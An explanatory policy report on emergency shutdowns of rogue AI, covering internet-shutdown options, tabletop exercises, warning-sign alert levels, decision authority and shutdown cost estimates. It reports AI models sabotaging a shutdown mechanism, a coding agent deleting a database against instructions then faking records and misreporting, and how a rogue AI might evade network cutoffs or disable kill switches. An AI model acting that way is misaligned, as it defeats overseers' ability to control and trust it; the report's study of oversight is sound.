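Shutting down the internet would in principle be less destructive, but the internet has no central switch. It consists of about 200,000 separately managed networks that pass traffic to one another, and many of the largest are outside the United States. Vermeer considers three approaches:

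- Governments could try to stop the large networks from telling one another where to send traffic. They would need control of nearly all of these companies at the same time, and a clever AI system might find routes through smaller networks.
- They could disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. American organizations run most of its central servers, which makes this the more practical choice. But saved copies of the records would keep many services working for about a day, and an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.
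- They could physically disconnect the places where networks meet and the cables between continents. There are more than a thousand of these meeting places and hundreds of cables, as well as satellites and private lines. Cutting the busiest would slow traffic without stopping it.

Even a successful internet shutdown would only keep the AI system from spreading and coordinating its copies. People would still have to find and remove each copy, and organize that work without the internet, while many essential services that depend on it were failing.

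The last option is to send other AI systems after the rogue one. Vermeer discusses programs that would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power the rogue system needs, and "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete its copies. He thinks these tools might work better than the other two options, though they are highly speculative. The defenders would have one advantage, since they could use whole data centers openly while the rogue system would have to steal its computing power.

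But an AI system strong enough to win such a fight might need so much independence that people could not control it either. The makers of the self-copying programs would want a way to stop them after the emergency, but the rogue system might discover it and use it to stop them first.

The three options could support one another, for example if hunting programs removed most copies and an internet shutdown kept the rest from spreading. Vermeer warns that even a combination might not be enough. He concludes that preventing such a crisis is extremely important, and that more research might find better tools. He adds that his options look poor partly because he assumed the United States would act alone and with little warning. If governments and companies had planned together beforehand, each could switch off the machines within its reach, and nobody would need to attempt a single worldwide shutdown.

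## Would the emergency be recognized in time, and who should decide?

A plan to shut down AI systems works only if someone notices the emergency and has the authority to give the order. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", in which RAND asked people to decide whether to order a shutdown with very little information.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

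RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts. One group was all officials, while another included only one official. The participants played the president's senior security advisers in a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and had to recommend what the president should do.

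The story begins with a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks are happening around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. One week later, investigators confirm that AI agents did it without human direction. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate with anyone, and their motives are unknown.

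Finding out who was responsible mattered most because the participants' preferred responses were incompatible. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to stop China from moving elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI system had done it, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks, which a government that had just sent warships toward Taiwan would be unlikely to get.

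The participants also suggested steps that would make sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A limited shutdown could therefore begin before investigators identify the culprit. But all four groups questioned whether the United States could carry out a wide one. They wanted to know which systems to disconnect first, and for lack of anything better they turned to the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which is too broad to identify individual facilities, such as pumping stations, to take offline.

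Participants said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward more aggressive measures, even if they were disruptive, so officials may be most tempted to order a drastic shutdown when they know least. Two groups also discussed what to ask of the public, but neither reached agreement. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

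The exercise is good evidence of what experienced people would ask for, but it cannot show whether their choices would have worked. It also made the problem easier by supplying a confirmed answer after a week, when real investigators might still be arguing. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes later exercises that RAND's European branch and its partners ran with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In their scenario, criminals use a government-backed model for cyberattacks. Ministers might hesitate to shut the model down because they had promoted it.

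### Warning signs

Intelligence agencies have long drawn up lists of things an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as moving troops, and then watched for them. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, apply this method to AI for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. They propose watching for seven kinds of behavior:

- scheming, in which a system secretly pursues its own goal while appearing to obey
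- manipulating people, especially vulnerable ones
- deceiving people
- resisting shutdown, correction or replacement
- acquiring money, access or other resources without permission
- pursuing a goal that only looked right during training
- drifting away from safe behavior over time

Researchers have already seen all seven behaviors. In tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs, although clearer instructions made some models do this less often. The sixth behavior is easiest to see in a video game. Researchers trained a program to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the middle, the program ran past it to the end, because it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin.

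Tkeshelashvili and colleagues then define six levels of alert.

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No warning signs |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that found the same sign |
| 3 | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern, or two or more signs in one system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, deliberate concealment, measurable harm |
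| 5 | Controls and corrections no longer work, and harm is happening on a large scale |

One of their examples shows how hard the scale would be to use. In 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the loss and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see deception, self-preservation and scheming in this case. Although the incident affected only one database, it also involved concealment and harm, so it has every feature of Level 4 except widespread incidents.

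They leave it unclear whether Level 4 requires all of these features or only some. If one were enough, officials would have declared a severe alert over the Replit case. If officials waited for all, they might act too late, since the authors warn that dangerous systems may already be in wide use by Level 4. They also warn that a loss of control could begin with behavior nobody thought to list, and that at the highest levels AI may act too fast for people to contain it. They don't estimate the current level or assign a response to each one. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* noted that there were still no metrics for loss of control.

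Detection may also get harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models are losing several properties that help people monitor them.

### From a warning to an emergency

Somani and colleagues found in July 2025 that nobody had set clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Governments and companies did not agree on which warning signs mattered most. Detection relied mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few independent checks. A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use.

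They recommend that governments and developers first agree on a definition and on criteria for detection. Researchers should then build standard tests, and governments should track large amounts of computing power. Developers should decide in advance who must tell whom about a problem, and practice this regularly. Governments should consider making companies report incidents, and should protect employees who come forward. That protection matters because a developer's staff will often know about a problem first.

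*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a more exact trigger. Before releasing a frontier model, its developer would write a "national security case", a set of claims about why the model is safe enough. Any event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident. If a company claimed that its model could not escape a test environment, for example, an escape would count even if it harmed nobody. The developer would have to report an incident to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it, and the agency could coordinate emergency containment. However, a company could write claims so vague that hardly any event would contradict them, so the agency would need the power to reject such claims.

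For incidents that cross borders, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* sets out eight criteria. Most require some assessment, but a few events would trigger escalation immediately, before anyone confirms harm. These include a model helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, someone copying model weights out of a company, and a developer losing control of its system. Acting this early saves time, but officials will more often respond to incidents that turn out to be harmless.

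### False alarms and the cost of waiting

Suppose officials check a detector once a day, and one day in 1,000 brings a real emergency. The detector catches 95 percent of emergencies and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of the other days. In 100,000 days there would be 100 emergencies, and the detector would catch 95 of them. It would also give 999 false alarms on the remaining 99,900 days. The chance that any given alarm is right is therefore

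95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 0.087, or about 9 percent.

This happens because ordinary days greatly outnumber emergencies, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Officials would get about four false alarms a year and one correct alarm about every three years. They might start to explain alarms away, much as OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alarm in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The true frequency of emergencies is also unknown. If they were ten times rarer, only about 1 percent of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

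A second check makes alarms much more reliable. If officials wait until another detector of the same quality also raises an alarm, and the two make their mistakes independently, a confirmed alarm is correct about 90 percent of the time, but officials miss about 10 percent of emergencies instead of 5 percent. The improvement would be much smaller if both detectors used the same logs, because an AI system that falsified the logs could make both wrong. A report from a victim, such as a hospital that has lost access to its records, is better confirmation because it comes from a different source.

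But confirmation takes time. If harm doubles every six hours, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/6) in *t* hours:

| Hours of waiting | Growth | Damage that began at $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 times | $2 million |
| 24 | 16 times | $16 million |
| 48 | 256 times | $256 million |

If the damage doubled every six hours, a company that took the full 24 hours to report an incident could let it grow 16-fold before the government knew. The damage may well keep doubling through the first two days, when officials have to decide, although it would eventually stop doubling as the attacker ran out of easy targets.

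Officials can reduce the conflict between speed and certainty by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. An alarm that is right 9 percent of the time can justify pausing one model for six hours while staff call its users and examine its activity, but not disconnecting a region from the internet. If the pause stops the harm, officials can take longer over the next decision. If the harm continues, they know that they paused the wrong system or that copies are running elsewhere.

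### Who should hold the decision

The best person to order a six-hour pause may not be the best person to order a month-long shutdown. The main candidates differ in how fast they can act, what they know and whom they answer to.

| Who decides | Speed | Information | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Minutes, if staff are on call | Sees the model's activity, but may not know about victims | Mostly to owners and customers |
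| Minister | Hours, if the law already exists | Has intelligence and reports from victims, but needs the developer's technical help | To the legislature and voters |
| Court | Hours to weeks | Hears the evidence that each side brings | Gives reasons, and a higher court can overrule it |
| Automatic trigger | Seconds | Only what its sensors measure | Rests with whoever set the threshold |
| International body | Days or longer | Can compare reports from many countries, if they share them | To governments rather than voters |

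Developers and other operators can act before anyone has proved there is a danger. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute paused its own riskiest cyber tests, without needing an order, after AI agents took action against real people. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing resumed around the beginning of October, after the institute tightened internet access and added live monitoring. But the institute is a public body and loses no customers when it stops a test, so its pause is weak evidence of what a company would do with its most profitable model.

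A minister can weigh harm to the whole country and knows things that a company doesn't, such as whether spies have seen a foreign government preparing an attack. But several agencies may each think another is in charge. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan left questions about authority and implementation unanswered. Officials in China have more guidance. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that a national standards committee there issued a guide in September 2025 for responding to security emergencies in generative AI services.

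Courts are more independent than ministers but depend on others to bring them a case. They can sometimes review an action after it happens instead of approving it beforehand. Under US law, the attorney general can authorize emergency surveillance of a suspected foreign agent and then has seven days to apply to a special court. A shutdown law could work the same way, with a judge reviewing each order within days. The judge would need technical advisers who don't work for the developer or the agency, because otherwise the court would have to trust one side.

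An automatic trigger is the only option that can keep up with a fast AI system, but a badly chosen threshold can make matters worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes if a major index fell 5 percent, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7 percent. The index hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, apparently in part because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped. Regulators then suspended the rule. An attacker who knew the threshold for an automatic AI cutoff could also stay just below it, or set it off on purpose to disable a hospital's systems. Triggers are therefore safest when they stop something small that a person can quickly restart.

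International bodies are usually too slow to order a shutdown. In January 2020, the World Health Organization's emergency committee met over two days to discuss the new coronavirus and could not agree on whether it was an international emergency. The organization declared one a week later, and even then could not order any country to act. If harm doubled every six hours, it would double 28 times in a week.

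International bodies could still pass on warnings and help governments coordinate. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that these bodies can prepare crisis procedures without waiting for a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its existing arrangements to market shocks involving AI. Participants in all four RAND groups wanted a private channel to China for dealing with a rogue AI agent. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* recommends using such a technical channel before publicly blaming anyone, so that countries can exchange limited evidence and explain their intentions. China and the United States would have to set up the channel beforehand, since neither would have much reason to trust a new one during an attack.

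No candidate is fast, well informed and fully accountable, so it makes sense to divide the power according to how disruptive each step is. A developer or an automatic trigger could pause one model for a few hours. A minister could extend the pause or order a data center to switch off specific servers for a few days. Anything longer or wider would need a judge's approval. There would be more mistakes among the steps that are easy to reverse, while more disruptive steps would require better evidence.

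### The fear that governments would misuse the power

Critics object that a government with the power to switch off AI in an emergency could invent or exaggerate one. Governments' record of shutting down the internet gives these critics reason to worry. The digital-rights group Access Now and its partners counted 313 internet shutdowns worldwide in 2025, across 52 countries, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023, according to Access Now's *When repression meets resistance*. Seventy-five shutdowns in 33 countries continued into 2026, compared with 54 that had continued into 2025.

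Armed conflict was the most common trigger in 2025, with 125 shutdowns, and 70 coincided with serious abuses such as killings or torture. In Tanzania, the authorities cut off the whole country for five days around the October election while security forces attacked protesters. Mishra (2026) reports a UNESCO warning that governments increasingly impose shutdowns during protests, elections and crises. York (2026) writes in *Digital Hopes, Real Power* that they were once rare but have become routine at politically sensitive times.

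The closest parallel to an AI emergency is Russia's shutdown of mobile internet in many regions, which the government justified as a defense against drones. Access Now replies that drones don't strictly need mobile internet and that many of the cuts happened where there had been no drone attacks. Ordinary Russians could not easily check whether a particular cut was necessary, and they would find it even harder to check a claim that a dangerous AI agent was hiding in the network.

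Internet shutdowns also happen in democracies. India had 65 in 2025, more than any country except Myanmar. The Wire's *India, Asia-Pacific and the Surge of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* notes that the seven countries that joined the list of those with shutdowns that year included Lithuania and the United States.

Access Now also counts the blocking of a single platform as a shutdown, and governments are not always responsible. In Myanmar, the military regime carried out 76 of the 95 shutdowns, and other groups carried out the rest. The rise from 304 to 313 is small enough that better reporting could explain it. But even a much lower count would show that officials cite security to justify cutting people off when silence benefits them.

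An order to stop one AI model would usually do less to silence people than an internet shutdown, because they could still telephone, publish and use other models. But a government might use such an order to switch off a popular chatbot that criticized it before an election, or to punish a company whose owner supported the opposition. It could also misuse the power by ignoring warnings about a model made by a friendly company. Broader powers would be more dangerous. A law that let officials cut whole networks over an AI threat would give them a new excuse for internet shutdowns, which many governments already impose.

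### Time limits, courts and reports

The simplest safeguard is an expiry date for shutdown orders. If every order lapsed after 72 hours unless a judge renewed it, four false alarms a year would cause at most 12 days of mistaken shutdowns. Lieu's bill in Congress sets no expiry date and keeps an order in force while the company appeals.

An expiry date does little to limit an emergency order if the official who issued it can also renew it. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and for more than four decades presidents have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. Someone else, such as a judge, should have to approve each extension after seeing fresh evidence that the danger continues. With a short limit, a dangerous system could restart if the judge wrongly refused an extension. The law could reduce that risk by letting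 a higher court hear an urgent appeal before the order expired.

India's experience shows the value and limits of court review. Its Supreme Court ruled in January 2020 that the government may not suspend internet services indefinitely and must publish its orders so that people can challenge them. Later that year, the government limited each order to 15 days. Shutdowns have since become less frequent, but officials can keep issuing new orders under those rules, and there were still 65 shutdowns in 2025. In Kenya, bloggers and rights groups have challenged four shutdowns in the High Court. A ruling could deter future shutdowns but cannot restore the access people already lost. An order that ends automatically therefore protects people better than one they have to sue to end.

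Legislatures also need enough information to see whether emergency orders tend to be mistaken or late. An agency could report every alarm and order, the evidence behind each order, and what investigators later found. Legislators might demand a second check before future orders if 90 percent turned out to be mistaken, or allow faster action if nearly all were justified but came two days late. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* argues that officials should decide before a crisis which powers they will use, under what conditions, and what evidence they will publish. An agency should withhold evidence only because of a specific risk, and someone should review that decision afterward. Otherwise, the agency could hide its mistakes by calling the evidence too sensitive to release.

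The law can also limit what an order may cover. It could require officials to name a particular AI system or set of servers and forbid them to block news sites, messaging services or a region's internet access. If an AI agent had spread so widely that only a network shutdown could slow it, the government would need separate approval from the legislature or a court. That would delay the response in the worst emergencies, but it would also make it much harder for a government to cut off a city during a protest and blame AI.

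## What a shutdown would cost compared with the harm it prevents

A lawful and narrow shutdown order is still a mistake if it does more damage than the AI system would have done. A simple rule compares the two. Let *p* be the chance that the emergency is real, *H* the harm if nobody acts, *e* the share of that harm a shutdown would avert, and *C* the cost of the shutdown. Society pays *C* whether or not the alarm is right, and avoids *p* × *e* × *H* of harm on average. Officials should therefore shut the system down if

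*p* × *e* × *H* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/(*e* × *H*).

Suppose a shutdown costs $50 billion and the disaster would cost $2 trillion. If the shutdown would avert half the harm, the probability of disaster, *p*, must exceed 50/(0.5 × 2,000), or 5 percent, for the shutdown to be worth its cost. If it would avert only a tenth of the harm, because copies are running elsewhere, *p* must exceed 25 percent. An alarm that is right about 9 percent of the time would justify the first shutdown but not the second.

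The rule is only as good as the numbers people put into it, and some of them are little better than guesses.

### Four sizes of shutdown

| What officials switch off | Estimated cost | What the estimate leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One widely used AI model | $40 million to $200 million a day | Accidents when work stops halfway |
| One 30-megawatt data center | £190,000 a day | Losses of the customers whose systems run there |
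| Iran's connection to the foreign internet | $30 million to $40 million a day, or twice that with indirect losses | Businesses that never reopen |
| Electricity in the Chicago area | $1.8 billion for one day, $15.2 billion for two weeks | Deaths |

The estimate for suspending one model is the least reliable because it uses invented numbers. Suppose 10 million people use the model at work and it saves each of them half an hour a day, worth $20. Suspending it would then cost up to $200 million a day, or $40 million if another model could do four-fifths of the work. This excludes the developer's lost revenue because customers would keep that money. Economists could make a better estimate by comparing companies that relied on the two models Anthropic withdrew in June 2026 with similar companies that used other models.

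*Data centres*, a briefing for the British Parliament (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), cites an industry estimate that the country's data centers add £4.7 billion a year to the economy. They have a capacity of about 2 gigawatts, so a 30-megawatt site's share is about £70 million a year. The estimate is rough because official statistics don't treat data centers as a separate industry, so the trade body techUK averaged studies from several countries. The harm from shutting down a data center depends on whose systems run there and whether they can run somewhere else, which the estimate doesn't measure. In September 2025, a battery fire at a South Korean government data center stopped more than 600 public services, some for weeks, and destroyed civil servants' files that had no other copy.

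The internet estimate comes from Iran, which cut most of its people off from foreign websites for about 20 days in January 2026, and again from February 28, when the United States and Israel began air strikes. An official of Iran's Chamber of Commerce gave the daily losses in the table. ASL19's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) describes a similar estimate by the fact-checking site Factnameh. Factnameh multiplied Iran's output of about $1 billion a day by the digital economy's 4 percent share to get about $40 million a day, or more than $2.5 billion for the first 66 days.

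That formula wrongly assumes that the whole digital economy stops and everything else carries on. Iran let selected companies stay online, and losing the internet hurts businesses outside the digital sector. University of Melbourne's *Why Iran can’t afford to shut down the internet forever* notes that blocking secure connections can disrupt companies' payments, logins and email. It also cites an estimate of $37 million a day from the monitoring group NetBlocks. The close agreement between the estimates is weaker confirmation than it seems, because such estimates tend to start from the same figures for the size of the digital economy.

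The effect of a shutdown is also hard to separate from the effect of the crisis that prompted it. The Internet Society (2025) tries to separate them by predicting shutdowns from elections, conflicts and earlier shutdowns, then checking how economies fare when its model predicts one. In its worked example, a day offline costs India 0.03 percent of the day's output, less than a hundredth of the share that Factnameh's formula gives for Iran. The example uses an assumed effect, so it is not an estimate for India, but it shows how much the answer depends on the method.

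A shutdown would cost far more in a richer country. If a country produces $30 trillion a year, roughly as much as the United States, and a tenth of that is digital, Factnameh's formula gives a cost of $8.2 billion a day. The $50 billion in the opening example would pay for six days of shutdown.

Exempting essential users would reduce the loss less than officials might hope. RFE/RL's *Internet Shutdown Adds To The Costs Of War For Iranians* reports that Iran began selling better internet access to businesses, but a spokesman for the country's guilds objected that sellers gain nothing from being online if their customers are offline. Similarly, a hospital that kept its AI system through a shutdown could still be disrupted if its suppliers and insurers lost theirs.

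The estimate for electricity has the most research behind it. Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory, asked households and businesses around Chicago how they would respond to a long outage, for example by renting a generator or moving away for a while, and used the answers in a model of the regional economy. It estimated that a three-day outage would cost $3.7 billion, with losses growing by about $1 billion a day after a more expensive first day.

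*Estimates of the Economic Impacts of Long-Duration, Widespread Power Disruptions* (Baik, LaCommare and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of an outage across all of Puerto Rico at $1 billion for one day, $5 billion for 14 days and $29 billion for 30 days, based on surveys alone. On average, each day from day 15 to day 30 would cost about five times as much as each day from day 2 to day 14. More than half of customers there have generators, but these help only for a while.

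The $29 billion total seems too high, although the researchers call their figures lower bounds because they exclude deaths, repairs to the grid and losses to businesses that still have power. The total is nearly three times what Puerto Rico produces in a month. Losses can exceed output if equipment is ruined, but probably not by that much. The researchers fitted a steeply rising curve to usable answers from only 64 large companies and public bodies, so their finding that costs accelerate is more believable than the amount. RMI's *Power outages cost more than we account for* adds that survey answers depend heavily on local conditions, so officials elsewhere should not use the figures unchanged.

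### The Iberian blackout

Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their electricity at 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, in Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years. About 60 million people were affected. The blackout let researchers measure the cost of losing power instead of asking people to imagine it. Trains and subways stopped, traffic lights went dark and airlines canceled most flights, according to *Consequences of the Iberian Blackout Stretch across Europe* (Pastucha, 2025). The official investigation, ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), found that poor voltage control and other faults made power plants disconnect one after another. Neither AI nor a cyberattack was responsible for the blackout.

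The outage lasted about ten hours on average, though it lasted much longer in some places. Spain was meeting 87 percent of demand by 4 a.m. and nearly all of it by 7 a.m., according to La Moncloa's *Consejo de Ministros* (2025), a transcript of a government press conference.

Officials attributed eight deaths to the 2025 Iberian blackout, half of them involving hazards such as generator fumes or candle fires. The true number was probably higher. In *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) used records from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died that week without the blackout, allowing for temperature, holidays and the pandemic. Over the three days that began with the blackout, Spain had 167 more deaths than expected (plausible range 28 to 300). More than half of these excess deaths were among women aged 85 and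 over. Portugal had no clear increase.

Over the full week, Spain's excess deaths were no longer distinguishable from zero. The blackout may have killed some very frail people who would otherwise have died a few days later, but a week's ordinary variation in deaths could also hide a real increase. The study is therefore evidence that the blackout killed well over eight people, but it doesn't establish how many years of life they lost.

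Estimates of the economic loss in Spain differ more than tenfold. The economy minister said that card purchases fell 55 percent that day, or about €400 million, and that people made up about €100 million of it the next day. CaixaBank Research's *The economic impact of the blackout in detail* used the bank's data on card, cash and online payments to compare the mainland with the Spanish islands and other places that kept their power. It found that household spending fell 34 percent, but that after two days of catching up the net loss was 15 percent of a normal Monday's spending, or less than €400 million.

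CaixaBank assumed that factories, exports and government work lost nothing, so its figure is probably too low. The economy ministry thought the final loss could reach €800 million, according to Crónica Económica. *Spain, Portugal count toll from mass blackout* (Powell, 2025) reported an estimate of €1.6 billion from Spain's main business lobby. The minister objected that such estimates use assumptions about how badly each industry was hit instead of data on its activity. The highest figure, €4.5 billion from the investment bank RBC, appears in a report by EPRINC (2026), an energy research group. That is slightly more than Spain produces in a day, which is hard to believe because the blackout began after noon and people could postpone many purchases. A loss of between €400 million and €1.6 billion seems most likely.

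Scaling up that loss in proportion to time would underestimate the cost of a longer outage. At €400 million per ten hours, two weeks would cost about €13 billion, or 0.8 percent of Spain's annual output. Berkeley Lab's model gives a loss more than three times as large, relative to the size of the economy, for two weeks without power around Chicago. Losses grow faster than the length of the outage because people can delay some purchases for a few days but can't delay meals for two weeks, and because batteries and generator fuel that last one night run out in a longer outage.

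Spain also had help that might not be available in a wider failure. Engineers restarted the grid with power from France and Morocco and from hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power. They had rehearsed the procedure, gas and oil supplies kept working, and the weather was mild. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite a finding that deaths from natural causes rose by about 25 percent in New York during the August 2003 blackout, compared with 2.4 percent in Spain over three days. The Iberian case is good evidence that a rich country can get through a day without electricity with moderate harm. It is much weaker evidence about a week without electricity, especially if neighboring countries have no power either.

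### Services that depend on AI

Many essential services already use older kinds of AI. Banks use it to block suspicious payments, grid operators to predict demand, and hospitals to spot possible strokes on brain scans. These are mostly small, specialized models, so an order to shut down a frontier model would not stop them, although closing the data center they run in might.

Much of what frontier models do, such as drafting letters, summarizing records and writing software, can wait a day. Cyber defense is an exception, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Switching off a widely used model during such an attack could leave hospitals and utilities without the tool they were using to defend themselves.

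Surveys of how many businesses use AI don't measure how many essential services would stop without it. Since January 2025, banks and insurers in the European Union have had to keep a register of the technology suppliers they depend on. If hospitals, utilities and public agencies kept a similar list of AI models, noting how long they could manage without each one, officials would have a much better estimate of *C*.

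Preparation can also reduce *C*. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could interrupt daily work around the world and that organizations need to plan for it. Returning to an older model is often the least disruptive plan, because a model that can do most of the work avoids most of the loss. The developer has to keep that version ready to run, and someone has to check that it doesn't share the fault that caused the emergency.

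Backup systems help most where even a short interruption is dangerous. An ambulance service could keep a simple dispatch program that follows fixed rules and switch to it for an hour every month. Ambulances would still go out under this program, though some would take slower routes.

Advance notice lets people finish a task, print tomorrow's schedule and call in extra staff. But when harm is growing fast, a full day's notice allows much more damage, and a hostile agent might read the warning too. An hour may be enough for a hospital that has practiced. If all these preparations cut the cost of the shutdown in the opening example from $50 billion to $10 billion, it would be justified at a 1 percent chance of a real emergency instead of 5 percent, so officials could act on much weaker evidence.

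### Forecasts of an AI catastrophe

The largest early attempt to forecast such a disaster was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. They made forecasts, debated them in teams and then revised them. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 percent of humanity within five years.

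| Median forecast for 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12 percent | 2.1 percent |
| AI causes human extinction | 3 percent | 0.4 percent |

Subtracting one row from the other suggests that the experts saw roughly a 9 percent chance of an AI catastrophe that people survive, and the superforecasters just under 2 percent. These figures are approximate because the difference between two medians may not match any one person's forecast. A collapse could also kill far fewer than 10 percent of people, and the tournament did not count those cases.

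Later surveys asked somewhat different questions. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a median 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. That figure is little help in estimating the chance of milder disasters. In a 2025 study closer to the subject here, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biologists and other specialists how likely a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people is. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. With safeguards on AI models and checks on orders of synthetic DNA, it fell back to 0.4 percent. All of these surveys came before the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, which might have changed some answers.

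Experts and superforecasters may disagree partly because people who fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying its risks. Superforecasters usually start with how often similar events have happened, and no AI catastrophe has happened yet. That method works well for elections and wars, but nobody has a track record of forecasting events 80 years away.

In 2023 the institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics discuss its risks for eight weeks, to test whether they disagreed because they had not heard each other's arguments. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell only from 25 to 20 percent, and the skeptics' stayed near 0.1 percent. The two groups largely agreed about what AI would be able to do by 2030. They differed more over how quickly the world can change and how much evidence an extraordinary claim needs.

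Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. In 2022, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems achieved it in July 2025. But the institute found that people who were more accurate on such short-term questions did not have noticeably different views on long-term risk, so this result doesn't show which group is right about catastrophe.

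In the rule, *p* is the chance that an emergency is real after an alarm has gone off. These forecasts cannot be used directly as *p* because they give the chance of a catastrophe before any warning. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, a 12 percent risk is about 0.16 percent a year and a 2.1 percent risk is about 0.03 percent. The chance after an alarm can be far higher.

### Whether societies recover

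The size of *H* depends heavily on how long the damage lasts. Suppose a disaster costs the world $1 trillion a year at first, and that loss falls steadily to zero. The total is $2 trillion if recovery takes four years and $20 trillion if it takes 40. The longer recovery lowers the required *p* in the opening example from 5 percent to 0.5 percent.

Cities have recovered quickly from severe damage. Donald Davis and David Weinstein (2002) studied 114 Japanese cities and found that those bombed in the Second World War typically regained their former share of the population within about 15 years. But the rest of the country could send them food and workers, and the United States provided aid. Whole societies have often taken much longer to recover. After the palaces of Mycenaean Greece fell, around 1200 BC, Greeks lost the use of writing for about four centuries.

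Haydn Belfield argues in "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk" (2023) that how bad a global collapse would be depends partly on what follows it. Survivors might rebuild, stay poor or build a worse society. History has many examples of regions recovering from collapse, but none of recovery from a collapse that struck everywhere at once.

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp, also of Cambridge, gives the main reasons to distrust the historical record. He thinks many past collapses were good for ordinary people, who escaped taxes and forced labor and in some places grew taller and healthier. They could escape because most of them already knew how to farm. In rich countries today, only a few percent of workers do, and their farms need fuel, fertilizer and spare parts. Some rulers fighting to keep power would also now have nuclear weapons instead of swords. Modern survivors would have advantages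 too, including millions of books, scrap metal and knowledge of germs, but these would help most after the first year, and food would be scarcest during that year.

Studies of farming without industry suggest that hunger on that scale is not inevitable. Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues (2024) estimated that if the world lost electricity and industry, average yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat would fall by 15 to 37 percent in the first year, while farmers used up stocks of fuel and fertilizer, and by 35 to 48 percent after that.

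The world grows more crop calories than people eat. Emily Cassidy and colleagues (2013) found that people eat only 55 percent of them directly. Another 36 percent feeds animals, whose meat, milk and eggs return about 4 percent of all crop calories, and the rest goes mostly to biofuels. People therefore get about 59 of every 100 calories grown. If harvests fell by 40 percent and people ate everything that was left, they would have 60, about as much as they get now. If harvests fell by 48 percent, they would have 52, about 12 percent less than now.

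Those totals make mass starvation look avoidable, but only if someone can move the food to where it is needed. The losses would be worst where farms depend most on machines and fertilizer, and grain in Iowa can't feed people in Lagos without ships and fuel. Governments would also have to persuade farmers to slaughter most of their animals quickly. If institutions had already stopped working, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario, people could starve even though the world had enough food.

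### Choosing between shutdowns

The rule compares a shutdown with doing nothing, but officials usually have other choices. Suppose they could pause one model for a day for $200 million and prevent 10 percent of the harm from a $2 trillion disaster, or shut down a national network for $50 billion and prevent 50 percent. If *p* is 5.5 percent, the network shutdown passes the test with a net benefit of $5 billion, but the pause is better, with a net benefit of about $11 billion. The network shutdown is the better choice only when *p* exceeds about 6.2 percent.

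The most drastic measures, such as the worldwide internet shutdown that Vermeer considered, often cause great harm themselves and have a low *e*. A shutdown that also stops people from repairing the damage or finding the remaining copies could have a negative *e*, and then no value of *p* would justify it.

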